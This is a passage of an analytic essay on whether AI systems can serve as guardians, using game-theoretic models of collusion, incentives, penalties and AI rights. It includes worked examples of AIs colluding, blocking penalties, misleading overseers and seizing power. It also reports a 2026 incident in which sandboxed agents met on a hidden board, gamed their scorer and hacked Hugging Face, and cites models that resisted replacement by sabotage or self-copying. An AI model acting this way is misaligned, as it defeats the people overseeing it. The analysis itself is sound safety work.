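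Debate could extend this advantage to arguments too long for anyone to read. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one is wrong. If the critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on, about 20 choices lead to a single step that the judge can examine. But the critic must first find the mistake. Elasky and colleagues mention theoretical work on persuasive arguments that are hard to evaluate, where even an honest critic may be unable to show the judge what is wrong.

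Some government work can be checked this way. A pension office can recalculate a payment from a person's record, and auditors can confirm that a budget adds up. A city can also require an AI to list the evidence for each decision, so that officials can examine the items one at a time. But these checks depend on accurate records, and an AI monitor may be the source of those records.

Other decisions can be checked only later and in part. If an AI predicts how many people will use a new bus route, the city can count the passengers. If the AI chooses between two flood defences, the city will see how the chosen one performs but never how the other would have performed. A bad result may be due to bad luck, and a good result does not prove that the other defence would have done worse.

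Many decisions also involve choosing between aims. No program can confirm whether a hospital should go where it will save the most lives or where people have waited longest for one. An AI that preferred one district for its own reasons could defend that choice with accurate figures and a reasonable principle, and it could have defended the other district in the same way. The experiments on debate and peer prediction offer little reassurance, because they measured success on questions with known answers, and peer prediction did badly in the humanities.

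The city can keep such decisions for people, or let the AI choose only among options that people can evaluate. Either restriction gives up some of what a more capable system could offer. Suppose engineers can confirm that one flood plan will protect 80 homes. The AI recommends another plan that it says will protect 100, but nobody can check its reasons. Let *x* be the chance that the AI is serving its own interests, in which case its plan will protect only 50. The AI's plan then protects 100 − 50*x* homes on average, which is more than 80 only if *x* is below 40%. The city can't find *x* by studying the plan, so it has to judge the AI by its training and past conduct, much as Glaucon trusted guardians because of their education.

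## Several AI guardians watching one another

A city that cannot judge an AI's flood plan could ask other AI systems to judge it. If they are as capable as the first, they may notice flaws that the city's engineers would miss, and no person has to be as capable as the AI systems. This is Hurwicz's circle of guards with AI systems in place of people. It works only if the systems report one another's misconduct rather than collude, and AI researchers disagree about whether they would.

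### Why collusion might be avoidable

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent collusion even among extremely capable AI systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler 2025), he divides a large project into separate jobs. Some systems compete to propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other systems that compete to find problems. Specialised systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others check budgets and milestones and report to people.

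Drexler lists conditions that help or hinder colluders, taken from his earlier technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*:

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems have to agree | Many have to agree |
| Dissent | A partial agreement is enough | One dissenter can ruin it |
| Similarity | The systems share histories and aims | They have different histories and opposed aims |
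| Communication | Any two can talk | Information flows through a few narrow channels |
| Repetition | They decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each decision stands alone and they see little |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows all of this | They know little about their situation |

He argues that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the right-hand column. For example, a variety of critics improves answers, and a model that starts each problem with no memory of the last gives more stable results.

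Whether a group of AI critics reports a problem depends on how willing each one is to dissent and how similar they are. Suppose 20 critics review a city's building contract, and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a fraud. The chance that they all keep quiet is only 12% if they decide independently, but 90% if they are copies of one model that always decide alike. A critic that does object must still persuade somebody. If the city rewards critics for every objection, they will invent some, so officials need a way to check what a critic tells them.

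A critic that will never meet the same proposer again has little reason to do it a favour, but human guardians also use repeated meetings to discipline one another. In Mohlin and colleagues' model, honest enforcers attack colleagues in bad standing, which requires remembering who they are. A designer who erases the guardians' memories to prevent favours also erases reputations, and then has to supply the incentives from outside.

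### Bargains that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks having AIs watch one another will stop working. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022), he imagines 20 superintelligent systems with different goals alongside humanity. He expects them to cooperate with one another but not with people, because they can reason reliably about each other's code and people cannot.

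In his example, an AI that designs tiny machines secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves a harmful design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves. Alternatively, the designer could hide a new AI in its plans where only a superhuman checker would notice it, and that AI would divide everything between the designer and the checker.

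AIs with different goals may still collude against people. Suppose each of two AIs values controlling everything at 1, and gets 0 if either people or the other AI end up in control. If the two overthrow people and toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average. The bargain becomes worthless only if each dislikes the other's victory as much as it values its own, so that the coin toss averages 0. A critic rewarded for exposing a proposer's fraud is opposed to the proposer over that fraud, but both may still gain from a larger bargain.

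Human conspirators also have trouble trusting one another, and schemes such as Stapenhurst and Clausen's poker game exploit this. AI systems might overcome this distrust. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or together build another AI to represent them. People could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

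Rewarding informers might not help for long either. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to children who govern a city of sociopaths and reward anyone who reports a plot. The children keep power only until the sociopaths can seize the treasure chest of rewards. Suppose an AI would get 50 for reporting a plot and 500 if the plot succeeded. It would gain more on average by staying silent if the plot had more than a 10% chance of success. The city can raise the reward, but it cannot offer more than it owns, and the plotters may be able to take all of it.

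### How soon such bargains might matter

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems act as people intend, rejects part of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022). He expects early advanced systems to be so messy that they will have to judge one another by behavior, much as people do. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises similar doubts that an AI's values may not fit a formula it could merge with another's, and that each AI may suspect the other of lying about its code.

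Christiano also argues that a critic doesn't need a motive to expose others, because developers can keep adjusting a model in training until it raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. He says checks and balances would fail only if AI systems both had a motive to cooperate against people and did not become useful critics when trained on tasks people can verify.

This moves the problem from bargaining to evidence, because training can favour good objections only where somebody can recognise them. The debate experiments showed that weaker judges can do this only sometimes. Christiano is hopeful because he thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. But he agrees that people would have very little chance of staying in control if incredibly powerful systems with the wrong aims were already running. His reply therefore helps most while AI guardians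 are not too far ahead of people. Drexler sets no such limit, and says his argument does not assume that intelligence must be limited.

Drexler and Yudkowsky and Soares also have different systems in mind. Drexler's advisers include systems that answer questions and pursue no goals of their own, so an offer of half the universe would mean nothing to them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AIs to have strange aims that nobody intended. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, they argue that a thousand AIs with slightly different strange aims would be no safer than one, since none of them would care about people.

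### When separated agents found one another

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill and put each in its own sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from other systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI.

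They found that about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents had shared an unsanctioned message board in the week of July 7 to 13, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, an agent started the board after deciding that its task had no legitimate solution. More than 50 others posted within a few hours, and together they found a way to cheat on the whole test. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune 2026).

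The incident is strong evidence that a designer cannot simply assume that AI guardians are separated. Stapenhurst and Clausen's players must not be able to show each other their numbers, and Laffont's regulators must not know what the others have found. Putting the AI guardians on separate machines would not have guaranteed either condition here.

The incident is weaker evidence against Drexler, because the agents met most of his conditions for easy collusion. A single internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for about 5%. The agents had similar tasks, and they could all communicate once they had the board. An agent could also benefit from the group's discoveries even if some agents didn't join. The incident does not show what would have happened if half the agents had come from another company and been rewarded for exposing the rest.

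The agents were also taking a test rather than guarding anything, and many had an unusually strong reason to cheat. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* (2026) quotes the report's estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. AI guardians might therefore not cooperate to hide a bribe, even if agents like these cooperate to pass an impossible test.

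At least one agent refused to take part. According to a commenter in the same discussion who quotes the report, it noticed what another agent was doing and wrote, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." Refusing would be good conduct in a bystander, but a guardian also has to tell someone. Drexler's condition that one dissenter can ruin an agreement holds only if the dissenter has a way to reach people and a reason to do so.

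### An AI that judges its relatives

The investigators needed AI help because they had about 1,300 long transcripts to read. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Their work is therefore a small, unplanned test of whether AI judges are fair to similar models.

In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to somebody else's software, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI that analysed the transcript did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to review the episode, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion quotes the investigators as saying that they did not see either AI plainly lying and had no specific evidence that either had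 understated the deception on purpose.

One episode cannot show how common such leniency is, or whether it comes from favouritism or poor judgment. For a proper comparison, researchers would give the same transcripts to models from several companies, hide which model produced each transcript, and compare the verdicts with those of careful human readers. For a city that relies on AI auditors, the cause matters less than the result, because a second auditor adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes.

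The attack may be another example of a shared mistake. Many agents wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for cheating to see an answer. Copies of one model might all make the same bad inference, but these agents could also have picked up the belief from the message board. They had also read a paper about the test, and one commenter argues that the test's published materials made the inference reasonable. A city that buys its auditors from different companies would reduce only the risk of copies sharing a bad inference, since different models can still read the same misleading document.

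The human investigators were also limited. OpenAI decided which questions they could answer, and they could not experiment with the model behind most of the attack. According to Greenblatt, METR took no payment, and the agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But critics in the discussion point out that OpenAI can decide whether to invite the investigators back, which gives the company some power over them.

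### What carries over from human guardians

Laffont and Martimort point out that a regulator with limited information has to guess what its silence is worth. This still applies when AI guardians see different files, but it applies less well when they are copies of one model. A copy cannot see another's file, but it may be able to predict how the other would answer an offer by considering how it would answer the same offer. A city that wants to make side deals risky should therefore use guardians with different training as well as different evidence.

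Offers of leniency can fail when the inspectors are copies. In the earlier example, two inspectors had each taken a bribe of 10 and faced a penalty of 30, and a reward of 12 for the first to confess made confessing the better choice whatever the other did. Suppose these inspectors are copies, and each assumes the other will do what it does. Each keeps 10 if both stay quiet, but if both confess, each has an even chance of receiving 12 or paying 30, for an average loss of 9. So they stay quiet, and would confess only if the reward were above 50. They can do this without exchanging messages, so cutting off communication would not prevent it.

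The threat of losing a job may also have little effect on AI agents. A human guard in a ring checks on a colleague because he could lose a good post if he didn't, but an AI agent may not value continuing to run. During the July attack, some agents agreed to end their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt reports that they did this for what they called the "collective", and that agents who had seen the forbidden answer considered themselves "poisoned".

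These agents may have thought they had nothing left to lose, or they may have counted the others' success as their own. Suppose an agent can give up its 10% chance of passing a test to raise the chance of each of 700 others by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the others would gain 0.7 passes and the agent would lose 0.1. An agent that cares only about its own result would refuse, while one that cares equally about every copy would accept. Becker and Stigler's bond would deter the first kind of agent if it valued the bond, but the second might willingly forfeit it.

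Copies do have the advantage that a city can restart an AI guardian from the same state and offer it the same chance to shield a colleague hundreds of times, while a human official can face a particular temptation for the first time only once. If the guardian would shield a colleague 1% of the time, there is about a 95% chance that it will do so at least once in 300 trials. The test works only if the city can recognise shielding and the guardian can't tell the trials from its ordinary work.

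## Whether incentives can bind a guardian that can change the game

The earlier schemes all set rewards and penalties for a known range of actions. A toll keeper can steal or be honest, and Rahman's worker can work, shirk or play solitaire. Hurwicz tests enforcement by comparing legal strategies with the illegal ones in the true game, so whether a rule is enforced depends on which strategies are feasible. If a guardian gains a new action, rules that were enforced before may no longer be.

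Myerson's weaker test has the same limit. Rules pass it if the legal strategies form a curb set, so that anyone who expects the others to obey does best by obeying too. Adding an illegal strategy can make rules fail this test but never pass it, because the legal strategies then have to beat one more alternative.

### How one new action breaks a rule

Suppose again that a city's AI awards building contracts. Favouring a builder is worth 10 to the AI, but the AI pays a penalty of 20 if the city audits the award. An audit is worth 1 to the city, because a clean one lets it borrow more cheaply and a bad one brings in the penalty. The AI then learns how to block the penalty, which costs it 2. An audit that ends in a blocked penalty costs the city 1. Leaving out the harm from bad awards, the payoffs are these, with the AI's first:

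| | City audits | City does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| AI awards honestly | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| AI favours a builder | −10, 1 | 10, 0 |
| AI favours a builder and blocks the penalty | 8, −1 | 8, 0 |

Before the AI can block penalties, the game has only the first two rows. The city always does better by auditing, and the AI's best reply is honesty, so honesty and auditing form a curb set. Once the AI can block penalties, the game gains the third row. The AI can then get 8 whatever the city does, and honesty is never its best choice. In the only equilibrium, the AI always favours a builder and blocks the penalty half the time, while the city audits one award in ten.

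Raising the penalty to 200 would not help, because the AI would block that too. If blocking failed one time in ten, a penalty above 80 would keep the AI honest under constant audits. If it failed one time in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 800. The city could also make blocking harder. If blocking cost the AI more than 10, the original penalty of 20 would work again.

One could object that nobody can change the true game, since it already contains every feasible action. If the AI could always have blocked the penalty, the designers overlooked one of its available actions. If it gained the ability later, the true game grew. In both cases, the designers wrote the incentives for a smaller game than the one the AI is playing.

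### Five ways to change the game

According to Hurwicz, how players play the true game depends on which actions are possible, what those actions lead to and what the players want. A capable guardian might change any of these. It might also change what players expect of one another, or which strategies are legal.

A scheme that depends on a list of possible offences fails when an agent invents an action nobody foresaw. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, recall that OpenAI rewarded an AI for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The AI learned to collect points by circling the targets and never finished the race. Rahman's contract has the same weakness because it relies on a full list of Friday's options. Even Hurwicz's tyre-slashing spikes fail if a driver thinks of laying a thick board over them.

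Becker and Stigler's bond fails if the guardian can disable the sanction, and so does any other reward that the guardian is supposed to lose for misconduct. For example, a guardian that can get into the account where the city keeps the bond does not risk losing it. OpenAI's agents attempted something similar in July 2026 when they attacked the scoring of their own test.

Changing what people believe defeats arrangements that rest on mutual expectations, such as Basu's laws and the ring of guards. In the earlier example, each guard checks a colleague only if the next guard seems at least 50% likely to be checking too. A guardian that carried the guards' messages could convince each of them that the next had stopped checking. All three would then stop too, without anyone taking a bribe. Myerson's council has a similar weakness if an AI prepares the evidence the members hear.

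If a guardian can change what people want, elections may no longer restrain it. Hurwicz's voters remove corrupt officials because they dislike the results of corruption, but an AI that advised most voters every day might gradually persuade them not to mind. An AI might also change its own goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the term "strongly strategic" for AI systems that could rewrite their reward functions (the rules that score their behavior), alter their hardware or manipulate people. An AI that can rewrite its reward function can give itself a perfect score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

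Finally, a guardian may be able to rewrite the rules lawfully, which defeats separate regulators and other constitutional protections. Lagunoff (2008), in *Dynamic Stability and Reform of Political Institutions*, models a society that uses today's rules to choose tomorrow's, and calls a rule stable if it selects itself. Whether it does depends on dynamic consistency, roughly whether people will later want to stick to the choices they plan now. In many common settings, simple majority rule has this property, while voting weighted by wealth does not. But a rule's stability also depends on voters' preferences, which can change. In Barbera and Jackson's example, simple majority rule would survive if amendments needed seven votes out of ten, because only six voters wanted a lower threshold. A guardian that persuaded one more voter could lawfully replace the rule.

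A guardian strong enough to use force can change the rules without winning votes. In *A Model of Equilibrium Institutions* (Guimarães and Sheedy, 2012), any group that fights hard enough can destroy the existing institutions and set up its own. The winners become a new elite and face the same threat of rebellion. People could not count on that threat to restrain a superhuman guardian, which might have no rivals strong enough to rebel.

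### What loyalty would cost

The model of the governor who could rebel gives a way to estimate what it would take to keep such a guardian loyal. Myerson's condition was

*H* ≥ *D* + τ, with τ = γ/(β − α).

*H* is the debt she trusts the leader to honour, *D* is the value of rebellion, τ is the penalty for each crisis, γ is her yearly gain from corruption, and α and β are the crisis rates without and with corruption. With α = 0.1, β = 0.5, γ = 2 and *D* = 20, a trusted debt of 25 was enough.

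Suppose the governor is an AI whose misconduct is harder to see, so corruption raises the rate of crises only to 0.12 a year. The penalty is then 2/0.02 = 100. If the AI could also gain 200 by rebelling, the city has to be trusted with a debt of 300.

| | Penalty per crisis (τ) | Value of rebellion (*D*) | Smallest workable *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original governor | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Misconduct is harder to see | 100 | 20 | 120 |
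| Rebellion is worth more | 5 | 200 | 205 |
| Both | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The penalty rises so much because a crisis has become weak evidence of misconduct. Five out of six crises under a corrupt AI would have happened under an honest one too. An honest AI would still lose 100 every ten years or so through bad luck.

The payments also grow. Under Myerson's formula, a governor whose credit has reached the limit is paid δ*H* + ατ a year until the next crisis. With a discount rate δ of 5% a year, this comes to 1.75 a year when *H* is 25 and 25 a year when *H* is 300. A rich city might well be able to afford this, but it would find it harder to convince the AI that it would pay.

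An AI's owner has the same temptation to break promises as Myerson's political leaders. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that an AI system is property under current law. It cannot sue over a broken promise, and its owner may take whatever it earns. The owner also gains by swapping an AI whose goals overlap 40% with the owner's for one whose goals overlap 80%, much as Myerson's leader gains by selling a governor's post again. An AI that understands this has little reason to trust the owner to pay any debt, so *H* may be too low even for the original governor's terms.

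The city could instead reduce the debt required to keep the guardian loyal. In the table, making misconduct as visible as it was before lowers that debt by 95, while cutting the value of rebellion back to 20 lowers it by 180. With these numbers, taking powers away from the guardian lowers the debt more than watching it better does, but the city also loses whatever the guardian did with those powers.

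The comparison with a governor is weak in several places. Myerson's leader always sees a crisis, but an AI that runs a city's records may be able to hide one. If a corrupt AI hid one crisis in five, the city would see 0.096 crises a year, compared with 0.1 under an honest AI. Any penalty for visible crises would then fall more often on an honest AI than on a corrupt one, which would encourage corruption.

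Large penalties can also distort behavior. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what isn't. This is why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores. Similarly, an AI that loses 100 for each visible crisis has a strong reason to prevent riots but little reason to prevent slow damage that nobody measures.

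Myerson's governor also cannot rebel while she is at court. Switching an AI off during its trial would be the closest equivalent, but this works only if the AI cannot resist and no other copy is running. The model also keeps *D*, the value of rebelling, constant. An AI that keeps improving may find rebellion worth more every year, so a debt large enough when it took office might not be enough later.

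### Contracts, courts and shared law

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such incentives, which he calls "incentive methods", in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on how people might control AI systems far more capable than themselves. These methods give an AI practical reasons to serve people even if its own final goals differ from theirs. His main doubt is that rewards and penalties work only while other parties can withhold something the AI needs or stop it from taking what it wants. If one AI gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world, the others could no longer punish it, and it could take any reward they had offered.

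A weaker AI may present a different problem, because nobody can write down everything it should be rewarded for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts always have gaps because people cannot foresee everything and courts cannot verify everything, and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons.

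Human contracts work despite these gaps because courts and customs help to fill them. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room but does not mention a vase that is in the way. The worker walks around the vase, expecting to pay for the damage or lose the job if it breaks. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to learn to predict what a community would punish and to count it as a loss. They admit that the outside penalties, such as fines and exclusion from business, seem hard to transfer to AI.

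If an AI can resist correction, its designers may have to compensate it before they can fix a bad reward function. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 30 by its present goal, but only 5 by that same goal after it is corrected. If it could block the correction, it would need at least 25 in compensation to accept it. It would also gain by becoming harder to correct, since it could then ask for more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers account for this "buyout" when they choose the first reward function.

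In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing a law with capable robots than about sharing values with them. If robots get what they want by trading under a law both sides accept, their tastes matter little. He compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a foreign country to live in, who have few skills to sell but need the locals to respect their property. Robots might respect people's property because they may use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing people would then weaken a law the robots also need.

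This protects people only if robots cannot rob them without alarming one another. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign traders became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because they could not recover loans from a debtor in prison. Lawless treatment of one group thus hurt trade in general, as Hanson's argument requires, but the Inquisition continued anyway. Robots might also find it easier than those traders did to tell who was at risk, because a rule that only humans can lose their property would give no robot a reason to fear for its own.

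### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose to give AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They have in mind systems of roughly human ability, strong enough to threaten people but weak enough to lose a fight. In their model, people and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs, with people's first, are:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
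|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Attacks include people shutting an AI down or retraining it. Threatening the AIs with legal penalties would not help, since they already expect people to shut them down.

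A right not to be shut down could lead to peace, but not in every case. People would still make the AIs work for them but would treat them better. In the model, this leads to peace if the AIs get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting and people keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Dividing the 5,000 from the one-sided attack into 3,500 for people and 1,500 for AIs meets both conditions, but no division could if the attack were worth only 3,999. People could also withdraw the right later, when honouring it became inconvenient.

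Trade works better because it creates new value. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and then invent another. In the model, each exchange under an enforceable contract gives each side a payoff of 3, and exchanges can continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. A contract not to fight would not work, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it.

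Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges would be needed for trade to beat attacking. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less today than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. At a discount of 5% a year, trade must bring each side at least 250 a year to match that 5,000. An economy with billions of exchanges could easily reach that, but a few valuable deals spread over many years might not.

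Trade also leaves mutual attack as a second equilibrium, so each side has to trust the other. Let peaceful trade be worth *V* to the AIs, and let *r* be the chance that people will keep the peace. The AIs do better by keeping it too if

*rV* > 5,000*r* + 1,000(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

If *V* is 5,001, they have to be 99.9% sure that people mean to cooperate, but if it is 14,000, a chance above 10% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would help even if it changed no payoffs, because it would signal this intention.

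They support the argument with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The groups in these cases could expect to go on needing each other, so we can learn little from them about a partner that expects to stop needing the other.

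The proposal suits an AI that trades more than it suits an AI that governs. Contracts prevent cheating because a neutral court penalizes whoever cheats. In the model of a single sale, a buyer who pays gets 3, while a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 without a court and 2 with one. If the buyer is also the court, it can get 5 again by refusing to pay. An AI that decides disputes would therefore need a separate court for its own contracts, with judges it does not control and officers who will enforce rulings against it.

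### When power shifts

Two sides that would both be worse off fighting may still fight if one of them is becoming stronger. In an example that Salib and Goldstein adapt from the economist Christopher Blattman, people and AIs are equally likely to win a war that destroys 20% of all resources. Each side would get an average of 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

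But suppose the AIs' chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. They could then expect 72% from a war and would accept no less in peace. That would leave people at most 28%, less than the 40% they can expect by attacking now. The AIs would promise people more than 40% forever, but next year nothing would force them to keep the promise. Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who thought that Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power made war inevitable.

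They argue that trade can avoid the trap because it increases total resources. If peace increased the total by half, the AIs could expect 108 of today's units from a later war, and people could receive up to 42. That is slightly more than the 40 people could expect by attacking now, but they would receive it only if the stronger side let them have nearly all the benefit of avoiding war.

Rights could also speed up the shift, since an AI that owns property can buy chips, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that moderately powerful AIs would almost certainly attack if they had no rights, so rights can at worst delay a conflict and make it more damaging. Their reply relies heavily on the payoffs in their first table. If the chance of conflict without rights were instead 50%, and people would lose half the time, their risk of defeat would be 25%. If rights then lowered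 the chance of conflict to 30% but raised the chance of losing it to 90%, that risk would rise to 27%.

### Binding a guardian before it is strong

Perhaps people can bind a guardian while it is still weak. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's rights. The AI would be forbidden to improve its own abilities without human oversight, get better at certain jobs that people still do best, or invest in weapons or political influence. It might also have to keep records of how it used its computers. Penalties would depend on how far a breach helped the AI escape control, even if it had done no harm yet.

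Such penalties would have to be large. If a breach gives an AI an extra 1% chance of gaining 5,000, the breach is worth 50 on average, and if regulators discover one breach in ten, the penalty has to be at least 500. The AI must own that much to be able to lose it, so its property serves as Becker and Stigler's bond, but the AI could also spend that property on becoming more powerful. A guardian that learned to hide breaches or block penalties would escape these duties like any others.

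Physical threats may last longer than legal ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an off switch would help even if it worked only some of the time. They also suggest an emergency system to cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which would hurt AIs much more than people. But people would then need guardians for the switch, and an AI would have good reason to disable or capture it.

People could also keep a guardian dependent on them for something it values. Suppose a city supplies an AI with chips worth 10 to it each month. Abusing its office would bring the AI a one-time gain of 200, but the city would then stop supplying chips forever. Ignoring discounting, the AI stays honest as long as it expects to need the city's chips for at least 20 more months.

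If everyone knows that the AI will have its own chip factory in exactly five years, the threat stops working after 40 months. The city would want to shut the AI down just before then, and the AI would want to act just before the city did. Each can repeat this reasoning, so cooperation may collapse long before the factory opens. Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on trade having no known last round.

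An uncertain end is less of a problem. If there is a fixed chance *h* each month that the dependence will end, the AI can always expect 1/*h* more months of chips, worth 10/*h*. It stays honest if *h* is no more than 5%, but technical progress or the AI's own efforts to become independent could raise *h* above that.

The suppliers must also act together. If ten companies make suitable chips and nine refuse to sell to a corrupt guardian, the tenth can charge it a very high price. Each company therefore has a reason to break the boycott, so the city needs another guardian to enforce it.

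It is harder to say how long an AI would depend on human labour. Salib and Goldstein don't expect people to remain better than AIs at most physical work for long, and think AIs will eventually be more efficient than people at every job the AIs value. Trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time.

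Since AIs can copy themselves, they are unlikely to run short of time, but they may run short of chips or energy. If chips are scarce, an AI may prefer to pay people to maintain its machines instead of using chips to control robots. People don't need chips to live, so it can pay them in something it has plenty of. If energy is scarce, the AI may prefer robots, because people need energy to live and a robot might do the same work with less. The AI would then gain by taking over the power supply and leaving people without it. AIs' dependence on people might therefore last a very long time if chips are scarce, but end soon after AIs outgrow human help if energy is scarce.

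### Whether an AI responds to incentives at all

All these schemes require the AI to want something that people can give or withhold. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI need not be conscious, as long as it pursues its goals rationally. They cite experiments in which researchers told AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models deliberately introduced subtle mistakes, tried to disable their oversight or tried to copy themselves to another server. This suggests that threats to an AI's goals can affect its behavior, at least in tests, though these threats made the models resist.

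Designers may still misjudge what an AI wants, because training it on a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue what they meant to reward. Salib and Goldstein describe researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the robot for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. A city could similarly promise chips to an AI that cared about something else, and discover the mistake only when the promise failed to restrain it.

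Whether rewards keep an AI loyal also depends on how much it wants. Suppose an AI could receive 100 units of computing power for loyal service, or rebel with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 units and a 90% chance of getting nothing. It would stay loyal if it had no use for more than 100 units, but it would rebel if it valued every unit equally, because rebelling would yield 1,000 units on average. Salib and Goldstein's example of an AI with an alien goal is one that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Such an AI would always have a use for more computers, so it would keep trading with people while it needed them but become dangerous once it didn't.

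Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building a penalty for wrongdoing into the AI itself, which would avoid some of these problems. A person who feels guilt or shame about breaking a rule suffers a penalty that no accomplice can cancel, and an AI that counted predicted disapproval as a loss might face a similar penalty. It could behave well even after people had lost the power to punish it. But people would have to trust that its training had succeeded and that it would not later change what it counted as a loss. Such an AI would be closer to Glaucon's well-educated guardian than to an official who behaves well for fear of losing a pension.
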